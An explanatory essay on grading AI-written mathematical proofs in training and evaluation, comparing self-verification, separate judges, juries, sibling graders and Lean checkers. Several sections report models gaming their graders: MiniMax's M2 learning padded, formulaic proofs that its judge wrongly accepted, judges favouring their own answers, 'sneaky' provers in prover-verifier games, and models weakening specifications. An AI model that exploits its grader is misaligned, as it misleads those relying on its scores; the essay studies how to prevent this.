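The protected version of shared weights did better than the frozen copy, which suggests that a weak grader needs training more than it needs independence. But the protected version also read each answer eight times, while the frozen copy read each answer once. The separate 20-billion-parameter model did best, and its lead could come from its ability, its separateness or the longer training. Dash and colleagues do not report results for a separate copy of the small model given the same labelled examples, which would have isolated the effect of sharing.

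Combining the rewards for the proof and the review may also affect what the model learns. Under DeepSeek's combined reward, an accurate review of a flawed proof makes the model more likely to write that proof than it would otherwise be. *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about images and scores its own answers, with a separate advantage for each task. This beat a combined advantage in all three areas tested, with the largest improvement in the self-scores.

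There is little evidence from proofs themselves, but it is not alarming. An experienced evaluator read a sample of proofs by *QED-Nano* (2026), a small open model trained to write proofs, and looked for signs that it was exploiting its automatic grader, Gemini 3 Pro. The evaluator found no clear signs of this and agreed with the grader on most problems, though the grader was occasionally a little more generous. However, the grader was a separate and much stronger model, and one person reading a sample could easily miss an error that the grader also missed.

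A direct test would start two runs from one checkpoint, with the same problems and the same expert-labelled proofs for training the verifier. One run would apply both the writing and grading updates to a single set of weights, while the other would train separate copies for writing and grading. Every few hundred steps, both verifiers would regrade a fixed set of expert-marked proofs to measure drift, and experts would mark new proofs from both generators, including some that the verifiers had accepted unanimously.

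## Do separate graders solve the problem?

A grader with its own weights cannot favor its own proofs, because it never grades any, and its standard stays the same when training changes the writer. It may also notice errors that the writer misses. *Maestro Order* (2026), a design for software that coordinates several models, recommends a judge that differs from the generator in its model, prompt or random seed, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.

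But a model can learn which flawed answers a separate judge accepts, as Wang's small models did with frozen judges on school arithmetic. The Chinese developer MiniMax had the same problem with olympiad proofs, then redesigned its graders and published an account of both attempts.

### MiniMax's single judge

*MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how MiniMax used reinforcement learning to train its M2 models to write proofs, with one judge scoring each proof against a marking scheme. A MiniMax blog post with the same title adds further figures. Neither names the model behind the judge, but both treat it as distinct from the model in training.

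The training scores looked healthy for several hundred rounds. MiniMax then compared them with scores from an independent grader. It counted a proof as a false positive if the training judge scored it at least 0.7 out of 1 and the independent grader scored it at most 0.3. The share of false positives rose from 2.9 to 8.0 per cent during training.

The proofs also grew from about 3,500 to 10,000 characters. The share that opened with "We are given" rose from 10 to 90 per cent, and 70 to 80 per cent eventually included numbered step headings or a verification section. At the hardest points, the model wrote phrases such as "it can be shown" instead of giving the argument.

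Chen and colleagues also had an independent judge regrade 30 proofs from the middle of training that had received full marks. It found 17 per cent correct, 50 per cent partly correct and 33 per cent incorrect. It gave them an average score of 0.55, against 0.99 from the training judge.

The independent judge also made mistakes. Chen and colleagues call it an expert judge but describe prompting it, so it was probably a language model. Two of the four verdicts they print contain false mathematics. One concerns a 2010 IMO problem that asks whether a series of permitted moves can leave an enormous number of coins in the last of six boxes. The verdict is that this is impossible because a weighted sum of the coins never changes modulo 2011. The official answer is that it is possible, and the first permitted move, which takes one coin from box 1 and adds two to box 2, raises the judge's sum by 3.

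The other problem concerns whole numbers of the form (x² − 1) ÷ (y² − 1), with x and y greater than 1. The M2 model claimed that no odd square from 9 upwards has this form. The judge refuted the claim with x = 5 and y = 2, which gives 8 rather than 9. (A correct counterexample is 225, from x = 26 and y = 2.)

In both cases the model's final answer was right, but its proof deserved a low score because it asserted the main step without proving it. The judge's verdicts were better than the reasons it gave for them. The exact false positive rates are uncertain if a similar judge produced them, but the rise in those rates is harder to dismiss because MiniMax evaluated early and late proofs in the same way.

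### Three judges and the lowest score

For its next generation, M3, MiniMax considered DeepSeek's approach of training a verifier from its own models. It decided that those models were not yet good enough at grading, and used the latest models from outside as judges. Each proof went through four stages:

1. Simple rules gave zero to empty, repetitive or overlong outputs.
2. An outside model rewrote the proof in a standard format, removing fixed openings, step headings and verification sections.
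3. Three judges, drawn from two models, scored the result. Two had a marking scheme, and one had to look for errors without it.
4. The lowest of the three scores became the reward.

The judges are expected to reject many sound proofs under this design. Losing one training example out of many does less harm than accepting a flawed proof, which trains the model to write more proofs like it.

MiniMax also discarded groups of proofs whose scores were nearly equal. The advantage formula divides by the group's standard deviation, so it can magnify tiny differences. Scores of 3, 3, 3 and 3.1 produce the same advantages as scores of 0, 0, 0 and 7. Without a filter, a slight inconsistency in one judge's scoring could affect training as much as the difference between a perfect proof and three worthless ones.

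The judges took seconds to tens of seconds per proof and noticeably slowed training. Neither account gives the rate at which they accepted flawed proofs, so there is no M3 figure to compare with the rise from 2.9 to 8.0 per cent. M3 was also a newer model than M2, and MiniMax changed several parts of the grading at once. The new design plausibly prevented a repeat, but the published evidence can't show which part was responsible.

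The strict grading also affected how M3 writes. Expert reviewers found its arguments correct but laborious on the easier problems, with long case analyses that missed the underlying structure.

### Joining the roles again

The outside judges were too slow and expensive to use when solving problems, so MiniMax trained a verifier of its own to imitate them. Its training examples came from the judge that had given each proof its lowest score. The verifier had to list the proof's errors and choose one of four verdicts, from "no errors" to "fundamentally wrong". Its reward was

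0.7 × (match with the outside judge's list of errors) + 0.3 × (match with its verdict)

A verifier that guesses the right verdict but names the wrong errors earns at most 0.3. MiniMax trained a third specialist to repair proofs, using flawed proofs and critiques left over from the first stage. It kept only the repairs that the outside judges approved. It then merged the writer, verifier and repairer into M3, the single model it released.

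The three specialists therefore learned from the same judges. If all three judges missed a certain error, the writer earned reward for making it, the verifier learned to call the proof sound, and the repairer could learn from repairs that contained it. Merging the weights added little to that risk, because the judges' mistakes already affected all three specialists.

M3 starts by writing 32 proofs for a problem. It grades each proof four times and keeps the lowest grade. In each of up to ten rounds, it picks four promising proofs, patches each one, and also rewrites each one using a different approach. This produces at most 112 proofs and 448 gradings. The search stops early once two proofs have perfect grades, since a single perfect grade may be a mistake. A knockout tournament among the best four proofs then decides which one to submit.

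MiniMax told its verifier to separate what is written in the proof from what the verifier has inferred, so that it would not fill in missing steps itself. MiniMax counts this instruction among its largest gains. The instruction addresses the failure seen in QEDBench, where judges passed a circular argument for a familiar fact.

The search raised M3's score from 27 to 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO and from 26 to 36 on the 2026 US olympiad. According to the LLM Stats leaderboard page *USAMO 2026*, two strong models graded the US olympiad proofs against experts' marking schemes, and the lower score counted. Chen and colleagues say that experts then reviewed the final proofs for both contests and agreed with the scores. All nine proofs with full marks were complete and correct.

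On one US olympiad problem, M3's search found a proof worth 6 points, but in the tournament the model chose one worth 2 because it preferred the style. The merged model still favoured certain writing even though its training judges saw only standardised proofs. Comparing proofs directly is still a reasonable way to choose among them. Mahdavi and colleagues found that combining it with individual grading worked better than either method alone.

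MiniMax's experience suggests that separate graders matter more in training, where the writer can exploit a judge's errors over thousands of updates, than in use, where an error spoils one answer. The evidence about use is incomplete. MiniMax did not run the search with outside judges in place of the merged model, so nobody knows how many points self-checking gained or lost.

### Hiding who wrote the answer

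An easier option than using a separate grader is to keep the same judge and disguise the answers it wrote. Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, using multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each model chose an option and explained it, then judged its own answer against another model's. They studied the cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right.

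An outside model first replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Judges then picked the correct answer more often. Mistral Small's accuracy in these cases rose from 26.8 to 33.5 per cent, and Kimi K2's from 28.8 to 32.2. Human raters saw no difference in quality between the original and altered answers. The changes affected judges more when the altered answer was their own than when it was another model's, so self-recognition probably explains part of the gain.

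Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers would be in the judge's style. Self-preference increased, because the judge could still tell the answers apart by their claims and favoured the one it agreed with. If style were the only cue, self-preference should have disappeared.

For proofs, this second result matters more, because rewording doesn't correct a false lemma. Even with the synonyms, Mistral Small chose its own wrong answer in about two thirds of cases.

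Rewriting a proof also carries a risk that rewriting an answer about a story doesn't, because a synonym can change the mathematics. A capable rewriter may accidentally fill a gap, so the original gets credit for an argument it lacks. The MathArena team checked its rewritten proofs by hand, but a developer cannot do that for millions of training proofs. MiniMax does not report how often its rewriter changed the content.

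### Sibling models as graders

A developer can also use a grader that is a different model from the same family as the writer. *Who Judges Matters* measures how impartial such a judge is on general questions. Models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families answered 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders, giving 9,312 judgments.

Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others does not separate bias from answer quality. By this measure Qwen looked biased by 16 percentage points and Yi looked unbiased, but Qwen's answers were the best in the study and Yi's the worst. The researchers therefore compared different judges' support for the same answers. Qwen's answers won 62.0 per cent of the available support from the Qwen judge and 54.4 per cent from the other three judges. By this second measure, all four families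 favoured their own answers, by between 3.4 and 8.4 points and by 6.7 on average.

The result held after the researchers controlled for human ratings of quality. Accounting for how predictable each answer was to the judge reduced the family effect by 61 per cent. This fits the view that judges prefer familiar text, but the study cannot show that predictability caused the preference. A panel in which one judge came from the same model family as one candidate disagreed with a balanced panel on 18.5 per cent of comparisons.

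The study did not cover mathematics, and the evidence from proofs is milder. In QEDBench, three of the four family bonuses were close to zero or slightly negative. Sibling judges may still miss the same errors, and Moshkov and colleagues have data on this from their Nemotron models. Their test used the same 300 proofs and outside jury described earlier, but combined the verdicts of several versions. The panel accepted a proof only if every verdict was favorable.

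| Versions grading the proof (eight readings each) | Flawed proofs accepted | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on writing and checking | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Fine-tuned and released versions | 3.4% | 75.6% |
| Fine-tuned version and version trained to write | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| All three | 1.1% | 82.9% |

The fine-tuned version accepted eight flawed proofs. The version trained to write rejected six of them, and the more lenient released model rejected two. The stricter model was therefore a useful second grader, even though it came from the same base model as the fine-tuned version. Some of the improvement may come from grading each proof 16 times, since Moshkov and colleagues did not test the fine-tuned version alone with 16 gradings per proof.

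The siblings' errors still overlapped. The released model accepted six of these eight proofs, or 75 per cent, compared with 32 per cent of flawed proofs in general. For the version trained to write, the figures were 25 and 12 per cent. Both were thus at least twice as likely to accept a flawed proof that another sibling had wrongly accepted as to accept an average flawed proof, although eight proofs allow only a rough estimate. One proof received full marks in all 24 readings, even though it relied on a false symmetry and an explicit counterexample disproves its conclusion.

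Strict grading also uses more computing time. The panel that Moshkov and colleagues used at the 2026 IMO rejected four out of five sound proofs in this test. A rejected proof stays in the pool and can still be submitted, so the main drawback is a longer search. The system had generated 707 million tokens when the last of its six submitted proofs was ready, and 2.31 billion when it stopped. When the panel was allowed to accept a proof with 14 favourable readings out of 16, it rejected fewer sound proofs (59 per cent) but accepted 17 per cent of flawed ones.

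### Verifiers that train alongside the writer

*RL Tango* trains a generator and a separate verifier in alternation. The verifier reads a solution step by step and earns reward when its final verdict is right, so nobody has to label individual steps. Both models performed well compared with other models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the verifier led on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in worked solutions. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate weights. The method also depends on knowing whether each solution is right, which is harder to determine for proofs than for problems with a final answer to check.

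Expert labels can fill that gap on a small scale. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter verifier whose reward depended on how well its explanation matched experts' notes on the proof. Under their eight-reading rule, it beat GPT-5.5 on held-out proofs. With enough expert labels, then, a separate verifier need not be larger than the best general models.

Prover-verifier games instead make the verifier weaker than the writer. The writer earns reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it plays an honest role and with incorrect ones when it plays a "sneaky" role. The verifier learns from the answer key to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Over several rounds, the honest writer should learn to write solutions that a weak reader can check.

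This training has reduced accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that a 2024 study by Kirchner and colleagues reached 60 per cent on school mathematics problems, compared with 80 per cent for a model trained only to be correct. In their own version, with a Llama 2 writer and a much smaller Qwen verifier, the writer reached 22.3 per cent, compared with 57.0 per cent when trained only to be correct. They note that their writer had no room to reason before answering, which may account for part of the loss.

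Kim and Lee's remedy separates solving from explaining. They train a solver only for correctness and then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites each solution so that the verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's answer. Convincing the verifier earns the translator reward if the solver is right and loses it reward if the solver is wrong. The combined system scored 56.9 per cent, almost the same as the solver alone, and the translations kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

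A proof has no final answer to compare, so a translator for proofs would need another test of whether it preserved the argument. M3's long case analyses may be a mild form of the same drawback, since its writer also learned to satisfy a demanding reader.

### Juries in published results

By 2026, developers were using juries to grade proofs in their published results. Anthropic used one to grade Claude Opus 5's proofs on the 2026 IMO, according to the model's system card. A model wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and Anthropic checked the schemes against public solutions. Claude Opus 5 wrote four proofs for each of the six problems without tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview graded every proof, and a proof counted as correct only if all three judged it correct.

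The panel accepted all 24 proofs. Anthropic had chosen one proof per problem in advance for human experts to grade, so no one could send them only the best proofs. The experts gave all six full marks, for a score of 42 out of 42.

Two of the three judges came from the same family as the model that wrote the proofs. Requiring unanimity limits the harm, because Gemini could reject a proof on its own. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was lenient with Claude's proofs in MathArena's grading of the 2026 US olympiad. A panel that rejects nothing also gives no evidence that it can detect flawed proofs.

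The expert grades are therefore the strongest evidence, but they cover only a quarter of the proofs. If eight of the 24 had been flawed, a random six would all have been sound about 6 per cent of the time. A sample of six makes a high error rate unlikely, but would often miss one or two flawed proofs. Experts could have graded all 24 without enormous effort, which is one advantage of a contest over a training run.

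### Checkers that are not language models

Lean checks a proof without regard to its style, and it rejects circular arguments no matter who wrote them. *Maestro Order* gives the general reason for preferring such checks, which is that their rate of false acceptance depends on how well the task is specified and does not rise as a writer learns to exploit them.

When Lean checks the proofs, it matters much less whether one model does everything else. *VERITAS* (2026) describes a system in which a single model, either Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna, does all the language-model work in searching for a formal proof. The researchers tested it on 244 competition problems that already had formal statements. If the model misjudges a proof attempt, it wastes time, but Lean still rejects invalid proofs.

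Translating prose into Lean takes many tokens, but so can strict informal grading. The Nemotron system generated an average of 385 million tokens per IMO problem, more than Bai and colleagues needed for any paper they formalized. Translation is harder to use in training. Translating the roughly nine million outputs in one pass of *DeepSeekMath*'s training would take about 100 trillion tokens, even at 11 million tokens each, the fewest Bai and colleagues needed for a paper. Developers can avoid this by training a model to write in Lean from the start, but it then learns to write formal proofs instead of prose.

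A pass-or-fail checker also gives a weak training signal on hard problems, because almost every early attempt fails and gets the same reward. For programs that come with formal proofs of correctness, *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) gives partial credit for the share of required facts that an attempt proves. It also checks that the model has left the specification intact, since a model can make any program "correct" by weakening the statement it has to prove.

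For some tasks, a language model can write a program to check answers instead of judging them itself. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes training a model to find counterexamples to false theorems. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a small program for each theorem to test whether a proposed counterexample worked. One of the researchers checked 177 of the programs' decisions by hand. Of 101 accepted counterexamples, 99 were valid, and of 76 rejected ones, 74 were invalid. The audit found no sign that the model had learned to exploit the programs, but with a sample of this size, the true share of accepted counterexamples that are wrong could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 per cent. The method suits counterexamples because a program can test one directly, which it cannot do with a prose proof.

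Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement is faithful to the original theorem. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) describes an attempt to automate this check. Where a trusted formal version exists, the logic solver Z3 can test whether a new translation is equivalent to it. The researchers used these exact verdicts to train a language model that answers "yes" or "no" when there is no trusted version. Its labels are more reliable than those of a judge trained on other models' judgments, but a language model still makes the decision on a new theorem.

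Having a model translate the theorem into Lean brings back the risk of a shared blind spot. If the model assumed that the graphs in a theorem about all graphs were finite, as several solutions in QEDBench did, Lean would correctly accept a proof of the weaker statement. A mathematician could notice the extra word "finite" by reading only the formal statement, since the proof may be hundreds of times longer.
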